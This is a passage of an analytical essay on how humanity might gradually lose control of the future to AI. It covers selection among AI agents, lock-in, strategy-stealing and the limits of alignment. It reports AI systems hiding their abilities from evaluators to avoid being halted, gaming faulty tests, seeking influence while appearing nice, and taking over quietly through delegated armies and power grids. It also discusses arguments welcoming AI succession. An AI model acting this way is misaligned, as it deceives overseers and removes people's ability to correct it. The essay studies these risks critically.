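Even if Hanson is right about all of this, cultures that compete to survive aren't under human control either, as the spread of farming shows. Some of what he calls drift is people arguing about their values and changing them on purpose, as the campaigners against slavery did. People may well have more say over their values than they had in 1700, even if people who hold those values leave fewer descendants. Hanson notes that AI systems could restore competition between cultures if they were free to develop cultures of their own. But the outcome would then depend on selection again, and people might not be among the competitors.

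### When influence becomes loss of control

An influence on culture takes control away from people if it leaves them less able to notice where their culture is heading and change its direction. New vocabulary doesn't do this, but a hidden slant might, especially if people have no other source to compare it with. The growing similarity of online text is still slight, but it is worth watching because it could leave people with fewer distinct sources to compare.

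People's contentment with their culture is a poor guide to whether they still steer it, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it. People could also keep a rich culture but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, yet have little power over the states they live in.

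Outsiders can look for some kinds of slant directly. Velez and colleagues point out that even covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could ask it the same questions every month and check whether its answers change. This would probably catch a company that suddenly started promoting a policy. It would be less likely to catch a bias that was there from the start, or one that grew slowly in every chatbot at once.

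### Using AI to decide together

AI could also help people make more deliberate choices about their culture. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study an issue together and recommend what to do, usually have 50 to 200 members. Studies of these assemblies find that members learn about the issue, often moderate their views and become more willing to accept decisions they dislike. But assemblies need venues, trained staff and payments for members, so few people can take part.

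Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI could remove much of this burden. An AI system could ask people to reflect before they comment on a divisive subject, sort and summarise thousands of comments, translate between languages and keep the discussion civil. People would still debate the issues and make the decisions.

There is some evidence that parts of this work. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI system write statements that groups of people with different political views could agree on, and 56% of the time participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's. In 2015 Taiwan's government used an online platform called Pol.is to find points on which supporters and opponents of Uber agreed, and it later put several of them into its rules. Pol.is didn't need a language model, because it groups participants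 by how they vote on each other's comments.

Much of the benefit of an assembly, however, seems to come from participants spending days listening to people they disagree with. Enríquez and colleagues accept that AI can't shorten this part without losing that benefit. They also warn that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views and that language models often flatter their users. A model that told each participant they were right would make deliberation worse.

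Whoever controls the summary would also greatly influence the result. At a minute per comment, one person could read 10,000 comments in about four weeks, so the summary of a city's consultation would be easy to check, but a million comments would take about eight years. Organisers could have people read a random sample and let participants object if the summary left out their view, but a small minority might not appear in the sample. A platform that asks people to slow down also needs funding, and most online companies earn more by keeping people scrolling.

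## Selection among digital minds and human descendants

Even if people use AI to deliberate well about their culture, whoever multiplies fastest could still end up making most of the decisions. This could take centuries, and it wouldn't require a coup, a war or an obvious mistake. The process is natural selection, and it could act on AI systems and software copies of human minds as well as on people whose parents have altered their genes.

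### What selection needs

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for selection. Members of a population must vary, later members must resemble the ones they came from, and some kinds must multiply faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects AI to meet all three. Companies adapt AI systems to different jobs, developers reuse old designs and data in new systems, and customers adopt some systems more than others.

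In 1970 George Price published an equation for selection that doesn't mention genes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is some trait, w is the number of copies each member leaves, and a bar means an average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right measures whether members with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures whether the copies differ from their originals.

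Suppose half of all AI agents never break the law (z = 1) and the other half break it whenever they expect to get away with it (z = 0). The lawbreakers earn more, so companies make three copies of each lawbreaker and two of each law-abiding agent. The first term is then −0.1, and the law-abiding share falls from 50% to 40% in one generation. But if developers retrain one in six of the lawbreakers' copies to obey the law, the second term is +0.1 and the share stays at 50%. People can therefore offset selection as long as they keep retraining enough of the copies.

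Humans have much less time to respond to selection among AI agents than among living things. Suppose one individual in a million belongs to a type that leaves 1% more copies per generation than the rest. That type will make up half the population after about 1,390 generations. With human generations of 25 years, this would take about 35,000 years. If companies replaced their AI agents every month, it would take about 116 years, and if they did so every day, less than four.

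### Bostrom's empty economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that evolution is not guaranteed to keep producing things that people value, even though it has so far led from single cells to minds that write music. He described two ways this could stop.

Two scenarios involve uploads, which are human minds running as software. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, such as ones for arithmetic and negotiation, because the modules do it better. Eventually nothing is left of the original person, and perhaps no consciousness remains anywhere. The economy could be larger than ever even if no one were conscious to enjoy it. In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but give up art, jokes and friendship to spend more time working. People do some of these things partly to show off their wit or health, and minds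 that could prove their abilities more directly wouldn't need them for that purpose.

Bostrom concluded that uncontrolled competition might eliminate every kind of mind worth caring about. He thought that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could reliably prevent this. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system.

The weakest premise in Bostrom's argument is that minds can compete just as well without consciousness or fun. Nobody knows what consciousness does, and it might be inseparable from flexible thinking. Play helps children and animals learn. But Bostrom offered the scenarios as possibilities, so his argument only requires that the premise might be true.

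### Selfish AI systems

Hendrycks predicts that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

He expects companies to get better results from an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" than from one told "don't break the law", because the first has more options. He also expects an AI system that runs a power grid to outlast one that people can easily switch off. He doesn't think the usual sources of kindness would protect people. Animals help those who can return the favour, but people might have nothing to offer much more capable systems. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be far more closely related to each other than to people. Groups of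 animals that cooperate can defeat groups that don't, but a group of only AI systems might defeat one that included people.

This argument assumes that people will stop deciding which systems get copied. Hendrycks accepts that people might keep this power forever but considers it unlikely, because competition pushes companies and armies to use whatever works best.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development looks more like domestication than like life in the wild, because breeders have foresight and can select for docility. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, and within about forty years most of the foxes in the experiment sought human company. In a later Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts that selection works as well in software as in animals and has a long record of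 producing aggressive creatures. The disagreement is therefore about who does the selecting. *Instrumental succession* (2026) adds that evolution shaped human goals to serve reproduction, whereas engineers shaped the goals of AI systems, so it is a mistake to assume that AI systems will want what animals want.

Domestication is a good comparison for AI today, because people still decide which models to train and how many copies to run. But breeders get what they select for, which isn't always what they would want on reflection. Dog breeders who liked flat faces produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, users who reward flattery will get more flattering chatbots, even though people still control the selection.

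Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people control how AI systems reproduce, from open "ecosystem" settings. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point out that their critic agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat and disputes only how close it is. They think uncertainty about the timing does not justify delaying precautions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but too vague for regulators. They propose testing whether a whole system of agents can evolve, as well as whether the model inside it is biased or deceptive.

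*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens when people restrict the copying of systems that they judge to be pursuing their own ends. If the control is strong enough, aligned systems multiply faster, even if serving people costs them something. A simpler version shows what this depends on. Suppose serving people costs a system a fraction c of the copies it would otherwise leave. People catch a self-directed system with probability q, and then prevent a fraction h of its copies. Selection favours the aligned system if

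qh > c.

If c is 10% and h is 80%, people have to catch more than one in eight self-directed systems. They might manage this at first and then fail as systems learned to look aligned or found ways to copy themselves without permission. If people lost control of copying altogether, h would be zero, and even a small c would make aligned systems rarer unless people could offer them something in return.

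A company could unintentionally create an ecosystem setting if it let an AI system decide which agents to copy and stopped checking those decisions. Humans would then no longer be directing the selection.

### Copies of people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines a world in which the new competitors are emulated human minds, or "ems". Engineers would make an em by scanning someone's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The em would have the person's memories, skills and sense of humour, but a company could copy it in moments.

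Suppose an em does work worth $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Any company can make $49 an hour by creating another copy, so companies keep copying. If the hourly wage halves every time the number of workers grows tenfold, it will reach $1 when there are about 440,000 times as many workers, which takes only 19 doublings. Human wages can stay far above subsistence for generations because it takes about two decades to raise a new worker.

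If 99% of ems refused to let anyone copy them for a life of constant work at $1 an hour, companies could still fill every job with copies of the other 1%. Hanson expected most ems to descend from a few hundred extremely productive people, and the em economy to double every month or so. Ordinary humans who had investments would live off them. He thought ems would still fall in love and find their lives worth living, since they would never be hungry and virtual luxuries would cost very little.

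If ems (emulations of human brains) are people, humans would still run the future that *The Age of Em* describes, but only a tiny and unusual sample of them would have any say. Even those few would have little choice about how society worked, because an em clan that took longer holidays would lose out to one that didn't.

The conclusion about wages depends on nobody limiting the number of copies. A minimum wage for ems would prevent the collapse, but it would put a country that introduced it at a disadvantage against others. Hanson also assumed that engineers would learn to emulate brains before they could write software with similar abilities, and this now looks wrong. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram isn't a working emulation. By the time anyone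 can build an em, AI systems will probably do its job for less. Unlimited copying would still push the price of AI work down to the cost of running it.

### Altered children

Human descendants could also change genetically, though slowly. Breeders predict the change in a trait's average over one generation with the formula R = h²S, where S is how far the parents differ from the population average and h² is the share of variation that is heritable. Suppose the trait is the desire for a large family, and people who have more of it have enough extra children to make S 0.1 standard deviations. If h² is 0.3, the average shifts by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, so a shift of one standard deviation takes more than 800 years.

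Choosing among embryos would speed this up less than many people think. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that picking the most promising of several embryos, using the genetic predictors of the time, would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points. Editing genes directly might eventually do much more, and could alter temperament as well as ability. If other families then chose more competitive children, a couple who preferred a gentle child might feel pressure to do the same, out of worry about how a gentle child would cope.

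Culture can change people much faster than genes can, as the last two centuries have shown. But neither genetic nor cultural change would end human control by itself. Altered descendants would still be people, and they could decide to change direction as long as they were still able to want to. A government that edited its citizens' children to be obedient would take away that ability.

### Would our descendants be any closer to us?

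Hanson thinks people who fear AI because its values might be alien are applying a double standard. Human values have already changed enormously, which he attributes mostly to competition, chance and new technology, and little to moral reasoning. He sees no obvious limit to how much further they could change. If our human descendants would have values we found appalling anyway, AI control of the future would be no special loss.

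He adds that AI systems would be our descendants too. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he defines "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of one's descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for ten thousand years. He argues that people are giving AI systems their habits of friendship, art, law and inquiry, and that AI systems will pass these on to the systems they build. He compares holding AI back to keeping everyone on Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed, even though those settlers don't exist yet and so are nobody's rivals.

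The space comparison doesn't address whether AI systems would care about the things humans care about, which is the point in dispute. Settlers would have human bodies and raise human children, so there would be good reason to expect them to care about some of the same things. An AI system trained on human writing can describe friendship well without valuing it. Hanson also argues that natural selection doesn't favour people who fight their own descendants. This is true, but what selection favours doesn't determine what people should want. Using contraception isn't a mistake just because natural selection would disfavour it.

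Human biology probably limits how far values can drift. Every generation gets hungry, fears pain and tends to love its own children, and determined attempts to change these tendencies have failed. For example, the founders of many Israeli kibbutzim strongly believed that children should sleep in communal houses away from their parents. But parents increasingly wanted their children at home, and the practice had disappeared by the end of the 1990s. An AI system need not have any such tendencies. Even for humans, the limits are wide, since people with the same biology have practised slavery and human sacrifice, and gene editing could remove some of these limits.

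In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AI systems to fit into the human economy to the claim that the systems will have human-like values. Hanson also expects laws to restrain AI systems much as they restrain people, but Carlsmith doubts that laws would do so if AI systems held most of the military power.

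Carlsmith finds the part about future humans more interesting. If Hanson is right, and people in ten generations would create a world that we would find worthless even if we fully understood it, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer it *more*. Human drift would be a problem in addition to AI, and it wouldn't make AI harmless.

Hanson's best response is to ask whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. We are, but Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would be glad of whatever produced their own values. If people accidentally created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad that nobody had interfered. Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the *Greeks* would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't controlled us. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if someone could persuade him that slavery was wrong.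 But Hanson can't give this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change in values.

I think this refutes the claim that losing control to AI would be no special loss because our descendants' values would drift anyway, but it doesn't settle how much anyone should try to steer the long-run future.

Carlsmith remains uneasy about trying to control future people's values, and leaving room for moral progress is different from locking in today's opinions.

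A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raises another of Hanson's points, that AI systems won't necessarily unite against people. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group and have little to gain from acting as one. A similar lack of unity among AI systems would make a coordinated takeover less likely, but it wouldn't protect against selection, which works through competition and doesn't require them to cooperate.

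### If the handover were peaceful

Some people would welcome AI successors. Hendrycks cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who reports that Google co-founder Larry Page saw digital life as the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He also cites the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects humans to lose their place as "the crown of creation" and finds this acceptable because humans will have been part of a grander process.

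A more modest version of the view compares AI systems to children. Parents don't usually see it as a tragedy that the next generation will run the world. Few people now wish that the landowning aristocrats had stopped the Industrial Revolution to keep their rank. If AI systems can have lives that matter, insisting that humans stay in charge forever might be a prejudice like that of an aristocrat defending his rank.

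The case for AI succession depends on what AI minds are like. To be worthwhile successors, they would have to be conscious, or matter morally for some other reason. Their lives would also have to go well, and they would have to care about something better than copying themselves. Nobody knows how to check whether an AI is conscious or matters morally, and Bostrom's scenario of the empty economy shows how competition might undo all three conditions. People who favour succession therefore have as much reason as anyone else to worry about leaving it to selection.

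People who accept succession by AI might reply that very intelligent systems would work out what is right. Hendrycks notes that this could protect people only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, if those truths are good for humans, and if AI systems act on them. Those who accept succession don't need the truths to be good for humans, but they still need them to be discoverable and AI systems to act on them. Even a system that understood ethics perfectly could ignore it, just as people often ignore what they know is right.

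Even on these terms, there is little reason to hurry. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, estimates that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of range. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of ruining the future by more than one in 500 million. This calculation leaves out the people who would die waiting for cures that AI might find. Their deaths are a reason to hurry for the sake of people alive today, but the case for succession rests on the distant future.

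Being peaceful also doesn't make a handover voluntary. Parents choose to have children, whereas most people alive today haven't agreed to AI successors.

### Why a loss might last

Dictatorships have always ended or changed eventually, because leaders die, their successors have different aims, officials disobey and neighbours invade. If this remained true, people who lost control of the future could expect a chance to regain it.

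Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in history. In "Weak point in most important century", he admitted that he had given only a rough case that societies could become stable for billions of years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the case in more detail in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), arguing that AI with human-level abilities would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

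Exact copying of AI systems could help an institution preserve its goals. A written constitution is short and vague, so later judges have to interpret it, and their interpretations drift. An institution could instead store whole AI systems that understood its goals and consult them about new cases. If the current systems seemed to have changed, the institution could compare them with the originals or start again from a stored copy.

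Error correction would keep the stored copies intact. Suppose an institution keeps 101 copies of its goal, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and every year replaces any that disagree with the majority. The goal is at risk only if at least 51 copies fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 10⁷³ a year, so it would almost certainly not happen in a trillion years. If each human generation instead passed on 95% of the founders' aims it inherited, only about 13% would survive a thousand years.

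But failures might not be independent. A flaw in the program that compares the copies could corrupt all of them, and so could a rebel with access to that program. Finnveden and colleagues propose having many AI systems check each other's work, which helps unless the systems share a flaw.

The institution would also need no serious rivals, or its perfectly stored goals would be of little use. AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey it, and it could try to spot competitors before they became dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues thought that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution, little except a hostile alien civilisation could overthrow it from outside.

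They claim that lock-in is technically possible, but don't say it is likely. It would require developers to be able to give AI systems lasting goals that the systems reliably pursue, and someone to gain enough power to exclude all competitors. The second premise is weaker, since no state has ever come close to having that much power. The goals don't have to be the ones people intended, because a dominant AI system could use the same methods to preserve goals that nobody chose.

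### Selection against lock-in

Selection and lock-in can't both determine the future at the same time. Perfect lock-in makes both terms of Price's equation zero, because no goal can spread at the expense of another if all systems have the same goals, and nothing new appears if every copy is exact. So anyone who predicts that competition will eliminate every value people hold is also predicting that nobody will lock anything in.

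Competition and lock-in could also follow one another. Competition might continue for centuries until one group became strong enough to end it and permanently set whatever goals had helped it win. Lock-in could then break down with distance. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a government on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply from there. If copying were even slightly imperfect, distant settlements could drift apart and begin to compete.

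The remedies for selection and lock-in also conflict, much like those for coups and rule by nobody. Bostrom's singleton could stop selection by limiting how fast anyone multiplied, but it would also be the ideal institution for locking in its rulers' values. Dividing power would make lock-in harder but let selection continue. *The Age of Em* illustrates the risk of dividing power, and "AGI and Lock-in" the risk of concentrating it.

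The methods that could preserve a tyranny could also preserve human control. AI systems with exact copies of a constitution could protect elections, limit the copying of other systems, and refuse to help anyone abolish the elections or the limits. They would have to preserve a procedure for making decisions rather than particular decisions, so that people could still change their minds. Some countries already attempt this on a small scale. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, lets parliament amend most articles but forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity.

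A rule of this kind still takes one choice away from later generations, and someone has to decide how much else it should cover. Competitors can gradually work around a rule that covers too little, while one that covers too much preserves the mistakes of whoever wrote it. People in 1800, for example, would have made some very bad choices about who counted as a voter.

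## Whether obedient AI systems would keep people in control

AI systems can protect a constitution, or anything else, only if they do what people want. Researchers call this alignment, and some think it would be enough to prevent a gradual loss of control. If every AI system faithfully served its user, people could ask their systems to protect their influence. An investor could ask which of her companies she no longer really controlled, and a minister could ask which decisions to stop delegating.

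### Copying the winner

Christiano (2019) made this idea more precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose an AI system with its own goals finds a way to gain influence over the long-run future. The assumption is that people with similar resources, helped by obedient AI systems of similar ability, could do much the same and gain about as much influence. People who start with 99% of the world's resources should therefore end up with about 99% of the influence.

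The name comes from games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move and then use the same method. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have one. Nothing guarantees that people and AI systems have the same moves, which is why Christiano calls his version an assumption.

In the earlier example of two fortunes, AI systems started out directing 1% of the world's wealth and overtook people after about 46 years, because their wealth grew by 15% a year and people's by 5%. If people's own AI systems copied the better investments, both fortunes would grow by 15% a year. After 46 years, people would be about a thousand times richer and would still own 99% of the world's wealth.

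But people also want to enjoy their wealth. Christiano imagines that the AI systems use all their resources to gain long-run influence, while people use only a tenth of theirs. The systems' share of influence is then

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%,

instead of 1%. This is a large loss, but it happens only once. If people's wealth instead grew one percentage point more slowly than the systems' every year, people would be down to half of all wealth after about 460 years, and their share would keep falling. Much of the disagreement about strategy-stealing is therefore about whether a human weakness costs people part of the future once or keeps costing them more.

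### Where people are at a disadvantage

People find it hard to say what they want. A parent who wants her children to become wise, for example, has nothing to count, unlike a system that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Christiano answers that people can leave the question open and ask AI systems for influence they can use later, such as money and control of a company. This is a good answer as long as people can tell whether they still have the influence, since a shareholder may own half a company on paper without being able to change anything it does.

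People are also easy to manipulate. A faithful adviser could warn its user about other systems' tricks, but the user would have to trust the adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) points out that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its answers affect how soon this happens. Before releasing such a system, a developer might check that no single answer could do much harm, but this check can miss the danger because an answer that is harmless to a sceptical user may harm one who has followed the system's advice for years.

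Threats work better on people than on AI systems. An AI system with copies in several countries loses little if someone destroys one copy, but a person has only one body and usually has a family who can also be threatened. Someone with an engineered virus could force people to hand over property even if those people had AI systems as capable as the attacker's. Vaccines and shelters would help, and might make protection a one-time expense, but people would need to have them ready before an attack.

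Staying alive costs money too. Suppose someone has wealth W₀, earns a return of r a year and spends c a year. After *t* years they have

W(t) = c/r + (W₀ − c/r)e^(rt).

With an annual return of 15% and annual spending of £30,000, c/r is £200,000. In the long run, someone who starts with £1 million does about as well as someone who started with £800,000 and spent nothing, so their living costs amount to a one-time loss of a fifth of their wealth. But someone who starts with £100,000 runs out of money in less than five years, and someone who starts with nothing has no share to preserve. Strategy-stealing could therefore preserve humanity's share of wealth while most people lost theirs.

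This calculation assumes that living costs stay the same while the economy grows. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people might live in luxury for a long time, until land, energy or some other basic resource became scarce. A family's acre could by then support millions of virtual minds, and the government or other AI systems might see the family as "criminally decadent" for keeping it. He admits that he can't conclusively rule out people collecting a small rent forever.

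Finally, people may not want to delegate to AI systems. If only one person in a hundred let capable systems manage their affairs, and everyone else fell far behind, humans might keep about a hundredth of the influence they could have had. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison is fair if the systems are aligned, but people would have to judge whether they are before handing over the decisions.

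### Obedient to whom?

Kulveit, Duvenaud and their colleagues reply that making each AI system obey its user doesn't change the incentives between users. If company A tells its system to make the company as powerful as possible, and company B tells its system to do so only in ways that keep people in charge, B will probably lose to A.

B's owners could avoid this handicap by letting their system compete as hard as A's and keeping only the rights to dismiss it and to decide how to spend the profits, which needn't slow the company down. This is the best response to the argument from competition, but it works mainly for owners. B's employees would lose their say either way, and the owners might find their rights hard to use after twenty years in which nobody had needed to understand the business.

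Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* makes a similar argument to Kulveit and colleagues'. He calls alignment part of "Phase 1". In "Phase 2", people have to keep control of the future while AI systems surpass them at almost everything. He expects people to fail by default, even if no system disobeys or conspires, because users will choose to let their systems run independently. He rejects the economist Tyler Cowen's assumption that every AI system will have an owner who controls it. Mowshowitz is probably right that many people will give up control of their systems, but a system can act independently for long periods and still pay its owner.

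The meaning of obedience is also unclear when several people give the orders. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes aligning one system with one person as only "the first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI into society. A hospital's AI system might have to serve patients, doctors, managers and insurers, who want different things. Even if each group had its own system that obeyed it perfectly, the hospital as a whole could still serve none of them well.

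Even a single system may have to choose between its developer and its user. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls a system "developer-aligned" if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend, and notes that such a system may refuse its users' instructions. Refusal is valuable if a user wants help with a coup, but it also means a perfectly developer-aligned system could give its developer more control and everyone else less.

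*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue against relying on alignment. In the model, aligned systems give people some of their resources, misaligned systems keep everything, and both grow in proportion to what they keep. If the aligned systems start with 99% of all resources and give people a tenth of what they have each round, their resources shrink by 10% per round relative to those of the misaligned systems, and they fall behind after 44 rounds. People's share drops to a baseline or lower if any system with resources is insufficiently aligned, so having one very well-aligned system isn't enough.

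This seems to contradict strategy-stealing, but the difference probably comes from what people do with their tenth. If they spend it, aligned systems grow more slowly than misaligned ones. If they let aligned systems invest it, those systems can keep pace. The result is therefore a good argument for saving, but weaker evidence that loss is inevitable.

People could also punish misaligned systems. As with the limits on copying described earlier, this works if the expected punishment is at least as large as what aligned systems give up, which here is 10%. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too. Suppose fully aligned monitors would catch 20% of misaligned systems and take 80% of their resources, and let z be the misaligned share of the population. The expected punishment is then

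0.2 × (1 − z) × 0.8,

which falls below 10% once z exceeds 37.5%. Beyond that point, misaligned systems spread faster the more of them there are. People may therefore have to catch the problem while it is still small.

### Would good advice be enough?

Davidson thinks that people with aligned AI systems would see such problems coming. Their AI advisers would be truthful and far more intelligent than any human, and could warn them that they were on course to lose power. He expects only a few countries and companies to lead in AI, so a few dozen people would have to agree. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He can't see a concrete way that Trump, Xi and the heads of the leading AI companies would all lose their power.

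Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough, so his estimate is only a rough ranking of the dangers.

Leaders often ignore good advice. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change since 1990, and global emissions have kept rising. But the harm from ignoring those reports fell mostly on other people, often decades later. A president whose adviser warned that he would soon be a figurehead would have a much stronger selfish reason to listen. To act on the warning, he would still need his rivals to slow down too, or a way to keep his power without falling behind them.

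An AI adviser would be less useful to most people. It could explain to a cleaner how robots had taken away her bargaining power, but she would still have nothing to bargain with. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens have very powerful AI systems of their own. Even if they did, a citizen's single adviser would be competing with thousands of government systems that were at least as good.

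Davidson accepts much of this. He thinks competition could take power from most people without anyone trying to seize it, while those who own capital and control AI systems keep theirs. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he discusses how a small group could deliberately use obedient AI systems to take over a large country. AI systems aligned with the wrong person could therefore be worse for everyone else than mildly disobedient ones.

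Davidson also tries to construct the most plausible story in which everyone loses. About 20 companies build leading AI models, and hundreds of others adapt them for customers. People prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies stop spending money on making their systems honest. Some people still insist on truthful systems, but they tend to dislike AI in general, so they use less of it and start fewer companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. Others decide they are in no position to judge an AI system's goals, even if its goal is to make paperclips.

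This story is more convincing than one with perfectly aligned systems, because it explains why the warnings fail without requiring a conspiracy or rebellion. But it does require the systems to stay slightly misaligned for years, which Davidson doubts would happen. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were reasonably well aligned, he expects they would make further progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If they weren't, they might sabotage the work, and people would face the more familiar danger of AI systems working against them.

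### Control without controlling AI

Alignment may also be less necessary than it seems. Chin and colleagues (2026) argue that people ultimately want to control things like their food supply and friendships, and might be able to do so without directly controlling AI systems. Londoners, for example, reliably get bread even though nobody in London commands the city's bakers. People can often control others indirectly, by setting limits and offering incentives.

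People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may lose the ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system has gained any power over it and each one did exactly what its user asked.

Controlling the future is different from controlling AI, because people can also have control indirectly, as customers do over bakers. But indirect control depends on having something to offer or withhold, and advanced AI systems might not need people at all. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* adds that even if AI systems did need something from people, competition among the people selling it could leave them with almost nothing. If several identical groups of people can supply it, each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

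People can also restrain a misaligned system without fixing its goals, by limiting what it can reach and checking what it does. Researchers disagree about whether such measures can work on highly capable systems. The measures also depend on the setting in which the system operates. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards. If the system distributes a country's food, for example, switching it off may be politically impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend limited permissions, automatic monitoring and response procedures that people have tested in advance, which would be useful even for systems that seem perfectly obedient.

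### When AI systems don't do what people want

In *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 essay, Christiano described two ways alignment might fail. He thought the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong.

In one scenario, AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Trial and error can find out what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is a poor way to help him work out whether he should. AI could widen this gap by testing far more strategies than people can. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating their customers and regulators. Investors would try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers would only convince them that they had. People would correct the stand-ins until the system became too complicated for them to correct without AI, which would rely on stand-ins of its own.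 People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer.

In the other, some systems seek influence for its own sake. Developers train AI by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that improve its score. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because pleasing its developers is a good way to get used more widely. Christiano didn't know how often this would happen, but thought it very plausible by default. He was somewhat reassured because training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to pretend.

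AI systems that seek influence could be hard to get rid of. If people gave more responsibility to the ones that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best way to gain influence. The systems would keep behaving well until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a rapid series of failures. If people had been good at stopping small failures, they might never have had a serious warning.

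The takeover could also be quiet. Generals might give an order that the army ignores, then find that their emergency response depends on the same AI systems. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said that people who have delegated their work to a more powerful collective system could find that it stops them from reversing course. A sudden takeover would therefore result partly from gradual delegation, since it is much easier for systems that already run the army and the power grid.

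### Telling whether a system is aligned

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems need more than dangerous abilities to undermine human control. They must also tend to use those abilities against people's intentions, or someone must direct them to. Some people might do this on ethical grounds, because they had become attached to an AI system and wanted to free it from its restrictions.

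Even harmful behaviour may not reveal which of Christiano's two problems a system has. Suppose a developer tells a model to break into a simulated company's computers as a security test, but someone mistakenly connects the test to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company. The model may have been pursuing a stand-in, ignoring signs that the company was real because it cared only about completing its task, or it may have been seeking influence through access to more computers. Investigators would see the same break-in either way, though an attempt to hide it would point towards influence-seeking.

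In Vaid's 2026 experiments, some agents wrote wrong code to pass a faulty test. They look much more like systems pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal than systems trying to take over. This makes deliberate takeover somewhat less worrying, but a system can also do serious harm while pursuing a task that someone actually gave it.

Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because an aligned model would pass a safety test, but so would a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

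*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* works out when a system would have reason to hide its abilities from evaluators. Let V be what the system expects to gain from continuing to run, and η the chance that the evaluation detects the concealment. Hiding pays if it costs less than

(1 − η)V.

In the model, if V is 100 and evaluators detect half of all attempts to hide abilities, a system will hide its abilities whenever the downside of doing so is below 50. This also applies to aligned systems if they value continuing to operate and expect people to halt them for being too capable. Better detection makes hiding less likely, and so does giving systems less reason to fear an honest result.

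### How much alignment would settle

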